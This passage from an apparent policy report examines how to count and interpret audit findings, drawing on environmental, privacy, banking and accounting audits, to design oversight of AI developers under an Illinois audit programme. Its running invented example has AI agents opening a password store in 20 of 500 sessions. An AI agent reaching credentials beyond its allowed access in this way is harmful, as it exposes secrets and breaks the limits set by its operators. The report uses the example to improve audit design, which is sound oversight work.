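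The researchers built a mathematical model to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. The regulator in the model has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The researchers estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment and found that the regulator targeted its inspections aggressively. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, the inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

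The threefold difference comes from the model, not directly from the experiment, so it depends on how well the model describes the regulator. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and they concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random inspections seem to have worked in California, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. Cal/OSHA chose firms at random only from dangerous industries, so its inspections were partly targeted. The California study also compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, whereas the Gujarat experiment tested additional visits to plants that were already subject to inspection. The thrift study resembles the California one in this respect, because supervision almost disappeared. A regulator could therefore get a lot from its first inspections and very little from doubling them.

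Illinois will have each developer audited once a year. Since there will be only a handful of developers, choosing between companies matters less than it did in Gujarat. The more important choice will be what auditors examine in each company. An auditor who picks practices to test from an alphabetical list will probably find less than one who has heard engineers complain about the password store.

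### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook, now Meta, had a perfect record of completed audits during one of the best-known privacy failures of the past decade. Its 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) led to an order, effective August 2012, that required an outside assessment of its privacy programme after the first 180 days and then every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, obtained redacted copies in 2018. They cover the periods that ended in February of 2013, 2015 and 2017. Facebook had all three assessments that were due, so coverage of the required periods was 100 per cent.

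Meanwhile Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected the personal data of 87 million Facebook users between 2014 and 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. Facebook found out in late 2015, well within the period that the third assessment covered. PwC nevertheless concluded in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The public learned of the scandal in 2018 from sources other than the assessment.

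Part of the reason may be what PwC set out to examine. PwC describes its subject as "Management's Assertion", which was Facebook's own account of its privacy programme, and it judged the programme by criteria specific to the company. PwC asked questions, made observations and inspected evidence, but its opinion, quoted in full in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, rests on the programme as management had described it. If that description lacked an adequate control over what outside app developers did with users' data, an assessor could confirm every item in it and still miss the problem. Illinois auditors will face the same danger when they judge an AI developer mostly against its own safety framework.

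The method is only partly to blame. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* notes that nobody outside knew whether PwC had heard about Cambridge Analytica. PwC may have been careful but misled if Facebook kept quiet, while its favourable conclusion is much harder to defend if it knew. The number of completed assessments is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

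However, The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that in 2019 PwC's next assessment found no properly designed control for detecting and handling privacy incidents, including third parties' misuse of data. PwC could not complete its work but wrote that it would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion that year for breaking the order.

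Facebook's controls may have deteriorated after 2017, but outside scrutiny seems more likely to explain much of the change in PwC's findings. By the time PwC did the 2019 assessment, the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, so the firm knew where to look and had good reason to fear another embarrassing approval. In a count of completed assessments, the critical 2019 report and the favourable 2017 report would each add one.

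### When more audits mean more safety

An additional audit is most likely to help if it covers something nobody has examined. Schubert and colleagues cite evidence that an inspector's first visit improves compliance the most. They also cite an American study in which inspections at one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. In another American study, companies caught breaking the rules in one state later broke them less often there but more often in other states. A developer might likewise fix problems in the model it expects auditors to test and neglect the models it uses internally. The first audit of an internal research model should therefore help more than a fifth audit of the public chatbot.

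Auditors also have to know where to look. The E&E Lab, a group of researchers who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, used nearly two decades of records to predict which facilities were breaking the rules on hazardous waste. It reports an 82 per cent increase in violations detected, at no extra cost. A count of inspections would not have shown this improvement. AI supervisors have no comparable records yet, so for some years they will have to rely on incident reports, complaints from employees and their own judgement. They will also need auditors who test what a company does instead of reading the company's own account of it.

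The consequences a company expects after an audit matter at least as much. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American plants and found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Research on workplaces supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Schubert and colleagues found studies in which high penalties improved the results of enforcement and low ones did not, and others in which inspections worked better if the inspector also ordered changes. They warn against generalising, because inspectors may save orders and fines for companies that have already ignored a letter.

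On this evidence, fines do more than visits, but a regulator can't fairly fine anyone without first finding a violation, so it needs both. The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size, so an audit there will have to work mainly through publicity or through managers who want to know what is wrong.

Whether a developer makes a repair also depends on what it costs. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15 per cent on average after an inspection, and that plants in industries where cutting emissions is cheap responded more. An engineer may need only a few days to block the route to a password store, but a developer that delays a new model by three months could lose its lead over a competitor. Audits alone will probably lead to many cheap repairs and few expensive ones, so a supervisor who wants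 the expensive ones will need a stronger threat.

Finally, the additional audits must not come from making each audit less thorough. A supervisor who spent the same budget on AAL-2 audits instead of AAL-1 audits would complete fewer but learn more about each developer.

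## Problems found: why the number rises and falls

Counting findings can distinguish between audits that look the same in a count of completed audits, such as PwC's favourable 2017 assessment of Facebook and its critical one in 2019. But a rise in findings doesn't always mean that a company has more problems, because the auditors or the rules about what they write down may also have changed.

### A formula for findings

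Three quantities determine how many findings an audit produces:

F = N × d × s

F is the number of findings, and N is the number of problems in the audit's scope. The detection rate, d, is the share of those problems that the auditors find, and s is the share of detected problems that meet the auditors' threshold for recording them.

Suppose a frontier AI developer has 40 safety problems, and its auditors detect and report 25 per cent of them, or 10 findings. A year later the company has 30 problems, but a better audit team detects and reports 50 per cent of them, or 15 findings. The number of findings has risen by half even though the number of problems has fallen by a quarter.

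| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 with a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist (N) | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Detection rate (d) | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Share recorded (s) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Findings (F) | 10 | 15 | 9 |

In the last column, the auditors record only the most serious 60 per cent of the problems they detect. The count drops to 9, although the company and the auditors' skill are the same as in the previous column.

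Outsiders see only F. Ten findings could mean 40 problems and a detection rate of 25 per cent, or 100 problems and a rate of 10 per cent. To find N, a supervisor has to estimate d separately, for example by planting known problems. But F alone is enough to show the trend in N if d and s stay the same from year to year. In that case, a fall of a quarter in findings means a fall of a quarter in problems.

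The detection rate, which is the share of a company's problems that an audit finds, seldom stays the same from one audit to the next. It depends on how much the auditors examine as well as how carefully they examine it. If problems are spread evenly across a company's practices, a team that examines half of the practices and finds half of the problems there has a detection rate of 25 per cent. If the team examines all the practices with the same care the next year, the rate rises to 50 per cent and the number of findings doubles, even if the company has the same number of problems as before.

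The company can also change the detection rate by choosing which problems to fix. Suppose that 20 of the 40 problems are easy to spot, and auditors find 40 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the other 20. They report 8 easy problems and 2 hard ones. The company then fixes only 15 of the easy problems. At the same rates, the next audit finds 4 problems, a fall of 60 per cent, although the total number of problems has fallen by only 37.5 per cent, from 40 to 25.

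The number of problems, N, depends partly on the standard used to define a problem. In Illinois that standard will largely be the developer's own safety framework, so a developer may have more findings than its competitors only because it promised more.

The formula also assumes that every finding is a real problem. Auditors make mistakes, so a company that disputes a finding is sometimes right.

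### The Federal Reserve raises its threshold

American bank supervision shows how changing the threshold for a finding affects the count. When a Federal Reserve examiner finds a serious deficiency at a bank, the Fed usually issues a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the bank must correct it as a priority. Both are findings, and "MRA" here covers both. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* (June 2026) explains that they go confidentially to the bank's managers and board, and that each one describes the deficiency and what the bank would look like without it. The bank has to fix the deficiency, and in bad cases the Fed can also lower the bank's supervisory rating or take enforcement action.

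The Fed issued new operating principles for its examiners in October 2025 and revised them in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) told staff to expect a significant shift from past practice. Examiners may now issue an MRA for a threat to a bank's safety and soundness only if the deficiency has caused significant harm to the bank's financial condition or would, if left alone, create a "significant probability of significant harm". A loss that left the bank less than well capitalised, for example, would clearly be significant. Examiners may still issue MRAs for violations of law as a separate ground.

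Examiners can still mention lesser shortcomings, but only as "supervisory observations", which don't bind the bank. A more serious deficiency will also normally become an observation if the bank found it first and promptly began a reasonable repair. This sensibly rewards banks for looking for their own problems. But it also means that a deficiency serious enough to be an MRA may never be counted as one, so a low number of MRAs no longer implies few serious deficiencies.

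#### The review of old findings

In February 2026 the Fed began applying the new principles to outstanding MRAs. PYMNTS's *Fed Pivots Supervision Toward Core Financial Stability* relays a Reuters report that the Fed planned, according to the internal memo, to downgrade some of them to observations. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up on Safety and Soundness Findings* (2026) describes how staff sorted the MRAs. Staff could leave an MRA open, close it because the bank had fixed the problem, downgrade it to an observation, or eliminate it because it didn't comply with the new principles. They set close calls aside for further review.

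The Fed finished the first phase in March and told banks the results by the end of the month. In the second phase, its staff worked through the remaining cases with other regulators and the banks, aiming to finish by mid-year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a similar review in a letter to bank chief executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

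#### How much of the fall was repair?

The number of outstanding MRAs had started to fall before the review. At small and regional American banks it dropped notably during 2025, to roughly where it had been before the bank failures of 2023. At large institutions it fell in the second half of 2025. The Federal Reserve gives these totals for the end of that year:

| Group | Institutions | MRAs outstanding | MRAs per institution |
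|---|---|---|---|
| US banks with under $10 billion in assets | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |
| US banks with $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| Other large US banks | 16 | 162 | 10.1 |
| Large foreign banks in the US | 17 | 174 | 10.2 |
| The eight largest and most complex US banks | 8 | 121 | 15.1 |

Comparing MRA counts between institutions of different sizes can mislead. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the eight largest banks have about 50 times as many MRAs per bank as the smallest group. This doesn't show that they are 50 times as badly run, because a larger bank has more places for things to go wrong and examiners watch the largest ones continuously, so both N and d are likely to be higher.

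The fall during 2025 came before the review began, so the review can't have caused it. Banks were fixing problems as usual, but the Fed had also announced new priorities in August and the new threshold at the end of October, so its examiners may have been issuing fewer new MRAs. National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (2025) links the decline to both causes.

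In 2026 the count at small and regional banks kept falling, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the review was one reason. Staff closed some MRAs because banks had fully fixed the problems, and closed or downgraded others because those MRAs didn't fit the new principles. The Fed hasn't published separate totals for the two groups, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the fall came from banks fixing problems.

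Some evidence suggests that many of the old MRAs concerned problems that banks had already fixed. The Federal Reserve OIG examined 15 findings from before the change at 13 large institutions. Six came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners look at the same subject across several banks. In five of the six, examiners took several months to close the finding after the bank submitted evidence that it had fixed the problem, because they tended to wait for the next annual review. By early February 2026, the Fed had also received evidence from banks' internal auditors for many of the MRAs still open from such reviews.

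This is fairly weak evidence about the whole population, because the OIG chose the 15 findings by judgement, six is a very small number, and some of the delay arose because examiners were asking banks for more information. But it suggests another reason a count can change. In a steady state, the number of outstanding findings equals the number of new findings per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. If examiners issue ten a month and close each after a year, 120 are outstanding. If they did the paperwork four months sooner, the count would fall by a third, to 80, even though banks were fixing problems no faster and examiners were finding just as many.

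A supervisor could separate these effects by publishing a simple ledger, as in this invented example:

| | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Outstanding at the start of the year | 100 |
| New findings | +20 |
| Closed after repair | −40 |
| Downgraded to observations | −25 |
| Eliminated under the new rules | −15 |
| Outstanding at the end of the year | 40 |

The headline total would fall by 60 per cent. If only repaired problems had left the list, 80 would remain and the total would fall by 20 per cent. The Fed publishes totals of outstanding MRAs but not the figures that explain the change from one total to the next, and it might struggle to produce them. When a senior officer asked how long staff took to validate repairs, they had to retrieve the information by hand because the tracking system couldn't report it.

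Bank ratings are a clearer example of a changed definition. Large institutions receive separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Until January 2026, a deficient rating in any of the three automatically disqualified a bank from being "well managed". A bank can now have one slightly deficient rating and still qualify. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that the share of large institutions considered well managed was below 40 per cent in 2024, around 60 per cent in 2025 and roughly 80 per cent in 2026.

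The 2025 figure is for the end of December and the 2026 figure is for the end of January, two weeks after the new definition took effect. Large banks can't have improved that much in a month, so nearly all of the last jump must come from the new definition. The earlier rise, from under 40 to about 60 per cent, happened under the old definition. Better management may explain it, or examiners may have become more lenient as the Fed's priorities changed.

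#### Reasons for the change and objections to it

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the review before a Senate committee, calling it an opportunity to "recalibrate" and denying that it reduced the Fed's supervisory tools (Bowman, 2026). She also promised that examiners would keep looking at non-financial risks, such as cybersecurity, where they threaten a bank's safety. Guynn and Williams warn examiners against focusing too much on procedures and documents that pose no material risk. The Fed also wants to treat banks consistently and tell them more clearly what is wrong.

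These aims are reasonable and could even make the count more informative. A total that includes trivial faults and problems that banks have already fixed is a poor guide to danger. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, made a similar complaint in a joint rule. According to the OCC (2026), examiners often inflated the count by keeping MRAs open after banks had fully fixed the problem, to see whether the fix would last.

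The rule drew objections that also apply to the Fed's threshold. The OCC and FDIC allow an MRA if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has violated a banking law. Some commenters wanted the rule to require a lower probability of harm, so that examiners could raise risks early. A few thought examiners could act only once a bank's conduct was already "unsafe or unsound", the legal standard for enforcement. The agencies replied that the MRA threshold is lower, and that a foreseeable event needn't be the most likely one. In their view, examiners could have used the new standard against the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

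The critics have a point about early warnings, which concern problems whose consequences are still uncertain. A threshold based on probable harm will tend to exclude these warnings first. Much then depends on how well examiners can judge probability. The OCC and FDIC declined to make examiners quantify it, because the numbers would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision. The Fed is developing quantitative tests, but these are for deciding how large a loss counts as significant harm.

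AI auditors would find such judgements even harder, because they have no long history of losses to draw on. In the invented example, the developer's AI agents opened a password store in 20 of 500 sessions, but nobody had yet stolen anything. To record a finding under a threshold like the Fed's, the auditor would need to argue that serious harm was reasonably probable. An auditor who wasn't confident of winning that argument might record an observation instead. The number of findings would then fall by one, even though the passwords were still exposed.

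The Fed has also changed how it looks for problems. It now conducts horizontal reviews of large banks only when it expects the benefits to outweigh the costs, and it relies more on examinations by other regulators. This may avoid duplicated work without missing many problems. But the share of problems the Fed finds may have changed at the same time as the threshold and the banks, which makes the fall in MRAs even harder to interpret.

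### Different examiners, different findings

Two examiners can apply the same rules to the same company and reach different conclusions. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave to the same American banks, using the same rating scale. The supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank's condition doesn't determine who examines it.

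Federal supervisors were systematically tougher and lowered ratings nearly twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. Someone who followed one bank's rating over several years might have seen it worsen and recover repeatedly, even though the main change was in which supervisor had visited.

Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to their federal counterparts, which suggests that the tougher supervisors were responding to real problems. The researchers attributed the difference in leniency partly to how much weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their resources. They found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

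Ratings combine many judgements, so this study doesn't show whether federal examiners detected more problems or took the same problems more seriously. Data from factory audits come closer to a count of problems found. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed thousands of audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported more violations when the team had more training and experience, and fewer when one of the auditors had been to the factory before.

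The researchers didn't have an independent list of each factory's violations, so they couldn't observe the detection rate directly. Trained auditors plausibly see more. They might also be more willing to write down what they see, perhaps because they are better at defending their findings. Either way, a brand that sent a novice to one factory and a veteran to another would be misled when it compared the two.

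If AI auditors resemble factory auditors, findings per audit should rise in the first years after the Illinois programme starts in 2028, as auditors gain experience. Legislators could take the increase as a sign that developers were becoming more careless, or that audits were making things worse. Findings may also fall over the years at a developer that keeps the same individual auditors, because those auditors have stopped noticing problems. A supervisor should record who carried out each audit, how experienced they were and whether they had audited the company before.

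### Which files the inspectors open

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors review a sample of an accounting firm's audit files and look for cases in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all inspected firms, the share of sampled files with such a deficiency, which is easy to mistake for a general failure rate, was about a third in 2021, 40 per cent in 2022, nearly half in 2023 and about 40 per cent in 2024.

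Nearly half of the audits inspected in 2023 were found deficient, but the rate for all audits may differ because inspectors choose most files because they seem risky, such as those of companies with a complicated business or a history of trouble, and only some at random. They usually review only parts of a file and concentrate on the difficult ones. The mix of firms also changes, because the PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most of the smaller ones only once every three years. A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient, since the auditor may have approved them on inadequate evidence.

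An example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a country has 1,000 audits, of which 100 are high-risk. Half of the high-risk audits are deficient, as are a tenth of the other 900. That makes 140 deficient audits, so the general rate is 14 per cent, compared with 50 per cent among the high-risk audits.

| | High-risk files opened | Ordinary files opened | Deficient files | Reported rate |
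|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 20 | 40 + 2 = 42 | 42% |
| Year 2 | 50 | 50 | 25 + 5 = 30 | 30% |

The reported rate is two or three times the general rate in both years. It falls by 12 percentage points in the second year because the inspectors opened fewer high-risk files, even though audit quality did not change.

Choosing files for risk is still a good way to find bad audits. In this example, 100 files chosen at random would contain about 14 deficient ones, while the inspectors found 42 in the first year. Gujarat's environmental regulator likewise found more extreme polluters when it chose which factories to inspect than when it visited factories at random. A supervisor has to weigh finding as many problems as possible against learning how common they are. It can do some of both by choosing most cases for risk and a smaller number at random, as long as it reports the two groups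 separately.

Stating how the audits were selected also lets readers correct for the selection, which they can't do from the figure of 42 per cent alone. A reader who knows that high-risk audits are a tenth of the total can multiply 50 per cent by 0.1 and 10 per cent by 0.9, then add the results to get the general rate of 14 per cent.

### Making findings comparable

The supervisor of an AI audit programme can't hold everything constant, but it can settle some things before the first audit, such as what counts as one finding. If three departments fail to keep logs of what their AI agents do, one auditor may report a single finding and another may report three. Either convention works if every auditor follows it.

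Definitions will have to change as the technology does. When one changes, the supervisor can apply both the old and new versions for a year and publish both totals. If the old definition gives 30 findings and the new one gives 18, readers will know that the new definition accounts for the drop of 12. The ledger of openings, repairs and downgrades similarly shows why the count changed for findings already recorded.

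Severity grades are a further protection. Only about 16 per cent of the findings that the Belfer Center gathered met its criteria for significant risk. A change in the other 84 per cent could easily swamp a change in the findings that matter. The grades might look like this for an AI developer:

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A failure that could lead directly to catastrophic harm, with no other control in the way | Any employee can copy the weights of the most capable model unnoticed |
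| Serious | An important control fails in practice | AI agents open the password store in 20 of 500 sessions |
| Moderate | A control works, but the company wouldn't know if it stopped working | Software blocks the agents, but nobody reads its records |
| Minor | A fault in the paperwork that doesn't affect a control | A manager forgot to sign a test report |

If findings are graded this way, auditors could stop recording missing signatures without changing the count of serious findings. The grade should depend on the hazard, and the auditor should note separately whether the company had already found the problem. That way, a company can get credit for its candour without making the problem look smaller than it was. The Fed's rule for problems that banks identify themselves mixes the hazard with who found the problem.

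A company that can't persuade an auditor to drop a finding may persuade them to grade it as moderate instead. Auditors' standards may also drift, so that they grade a finding as moderate when they would have called it serious a year earlier. A supervisor can check for drift by giving several auditors the same set of old cases every year, without the original grades, and comparing their grades. It should also keep the first grade on record when somebody changes it, together with the reason. Adding the grades up into a single score would hide this detail again, because somebody would have to decide how many minor findings, such as missing signatures, equal a serious one, such as a stolen model.

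Finally, auditors should report with each finding how many things they examined and how they chose them. "Agents opened the password store" counts as one finding whether it happened in 20 of 500 sessions or in 400. If the auditor drew the 500 sessions at random, 20 failures suggest that agents open the password store in about 2.5 to 6 per cent of all sessions, and next year's auditor can repeat the exercise. If the auditor picked sessions in which agents were working on the servers, the rate applies only to that sort of work, and next year's auditor must pick the same sort for a fair comparison.

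## Problems missed: how to test what auditors overlook

Nobody can calculate an audit's detection rate from its report, because auditors can't list what they overlooked. A supervisor can estimate the rate by having someone repeat part of an audit, by comparing examiners who visit similar companies, by sending two teams to the same company, or by planting known problems and counting how many the auditors report. Each method's estimate will be wrong if a particular assumption fails.

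All four measure the share of problems that auditors both notice and report. An auditor who notices a problem but doesn't report it is therefore counted the same as one who never noticed it, even though better training won't help in the first case.

### Back-checks in Gujarat

The best evidence on back-checks comes from Gujarat, where the researchers who doubled the number of plant inspections ran another experiment at the same time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that experiment, which changed how private auditors of industrial plants were assigned and paid.

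Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

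The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
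- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

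Under the old system, the audit reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. The auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

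The published averages for all pollutants allow a rough calculation of how many violations the auditors reported:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the back-check figure | 35% | 86% |

The last row is close to a detection rate, although it compares totals and would be too high if auditors had wrongly reported some clean readings as violations. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' working terms, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

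#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants with reformed audits polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which mostly remained over the limit.

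The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have led plants to clean up when they expected a severe penalty.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping these cuts the estimated reduction to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

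The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the back-checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments mattered, but they began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after a back-check at one of them. The higher fee alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept it and still measured nothing. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. However, they observed only two years, and back-checkers might have started to collude with auditors over a longer period.

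#### Back-checks of AI audits

Judging an auditor by a back-check means assuming that the second result is right and that both people examined the same thing. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings. The problem is worse with AI developers because they often change their models and software. A back-checker should work from saved copies of the models and records that the auditor used. In the invented case of the password store, the back-checker would take the same 500 agent sessions and count again.

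Such a check would catch an auditor who miscounted or never opened the logs, but not a weakness in the method itself. If the logs leave out some of the routes to the passwords, both people will count 20 sessions and miss the ones that used the unlogged routes.

### A second look at New York's hiring audits

Someone can also test the body that supervises auditors by repeating its reviews. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City enforces Local Law 144, the law on bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If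 all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city had found about 6 per cent of them.

That figure is less certain than the ones from Gujarat because it depends on how two public offices interpreted the same law, rather than on whether a pollution reading was above a limit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the subjects of the 17 potential violations: the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. (Both work for a consultancy that offers help with such audits.) The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to commit to a full investigation of the 17. Unless it investigates, nobody will know how many were real. A supervisor that plans back-checks should decide beforehand who will settle such disagreements.

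Even so, a gap between one problem and 17 is hard to explain by interpretation alone. DLA Piper relays the Comptroller's explanation that the city had neither followed its own formal enforcement workbook nor consulted its technology office. Both steps would have taken little effort. The city has since agreed to consult the technology office and strengthen its reviews.

The 32 companies had all posted an audit, so the comparison also can't show how many companies should have posted one and didn't.

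### Random selection and repeated inspections

Random selection prevents bias in which cases are audited, but it doesn't correct for what auditors overlook in them. If auditors find 10 problems in 100 randomly chosen practices, they would probably find about 100 in 1,000, but the number that exist could be far higher. For example, random audits of American taxpayers have missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries.

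*Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999), which takes its examples from American federal taxes, lists three ways to estimate what ordinary checks overlook. One is to examine a small part of the population much more intensively. Suppose that ordinary auditors report 30 problems in 200 practices. Specialists then spend weeks on 40 of those practices, chosen at random, and find 15 problems, while the ordinary auditors had reported 6 in the same 40. The ordinary auditors' detection rate is therefore 40 per cent, and the estimated total across all 200 practices is about 75 problems. If the specialists also overlooked some, the true rate is lower and the total higher.

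#### Estimating violations and detection together

A supervisor that can't afford specialists may still learn from differences between its examiners. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used records of more than a thousand inspections by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A violation is recorded only if the plant breaks a rule and the inspector notices, so Feinstein modelled both events together, an approach now known as detection-controlled estimation.

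In a simplified example, two inspectors visit similar plants on a fixed rota. Anna records an average of three violations per visit and Ben records 1.5. Because the plants are similar, the difference must come from the inspectors, so Ben's detection rate must be half of Anna's.

| If Anna's detection rate is | Ben's is | Violations per plant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 3 |
| 50% | 25% | 6 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 12 |

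All three rows fit the records equally well. To choose between them, a researcher needs more information or a further assumption, such as a set of thoroughly examined cases, an assumption that the best inspector finds everything, or an assumption about the statistical pattern of violations. *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data* (Feinstein, 2004) proposed using a calibration sample from random tax audits. The IRS, the American tax authority, used detection-controlled estimation in its estimates of unpaid tax for years from 2001 to 2014–2016.

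The comparison fails if the better inspectors go to the worse plants, because Anna would then record more violations than Ben even if she were no more observant. American state and federal bank supervisors avoid this problem by taking turns examining banks on a fixed schedule.

Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. A violation that an inspector records in June may have begun in May, or a colleague may have overlooked it in March. AI auditors could often tell which from dated records. If the logs show that agents were already opening the password store during last year's audit, last year's auditor missed the problem. A supervisor could require auditors to state, for every finding, when the problem began. This would take almost no extra work and would give a minimum count of missed problems, since it would leave out those that every auditor has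 missed.

The full statistical method suits AI audits less well because there are so few of them. Five developers, each audited once a year, would take 200 years to produce a thousand audits. Treating each practice as a separate case would give more data, but practices at one company share managers, software and habits, so 40 practices at one company are much less informative than 40 from 40 different companies.

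### Overlap between two teams

Two teams can provide an estimate from a single company. Suppose that teams A and B audit the same developer at the same time without talking to each other. Team A finds 12 problems, team B finds 10, and 6 problems are on both lists. Team A therefore found 6 of the 10 problems on team B's list, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the company's problems, its 12 findings are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 20. The general formula is:

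N = n₁ × n₂ / m

N is the estimated number of problems, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found, and m is the number both found. Here N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 problems, so they both missed an estimated 4. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

#### Why the estimate is usually too low

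The formula works only if team B is no more likely to find a problem that team A found than one that team A missed. Teams that share methods break this condition, because the same problems are easy for both. Suppose that a company has 40 problems, half of them easy to spot with standard tests and half hard:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each team | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 14 |
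| Found by both, on average | 7.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

The formula gives 14 × 14 / 7.4, or about 26 problems instead of 40. The teams together found about 21, so the supervisor would believe that 6 remained when there were 19. The estimate is too low because the teams had the same strengths and weaknesses, even though they didn't copy from each other.

The size of the error depends on how closely the teams' chances of finding each problem move together. If p and q are the two teams' average detection rates, and c is the covariance between their chances across all the problems, the estimate is roughly:

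estimated N = true N / (1 + c / pq)

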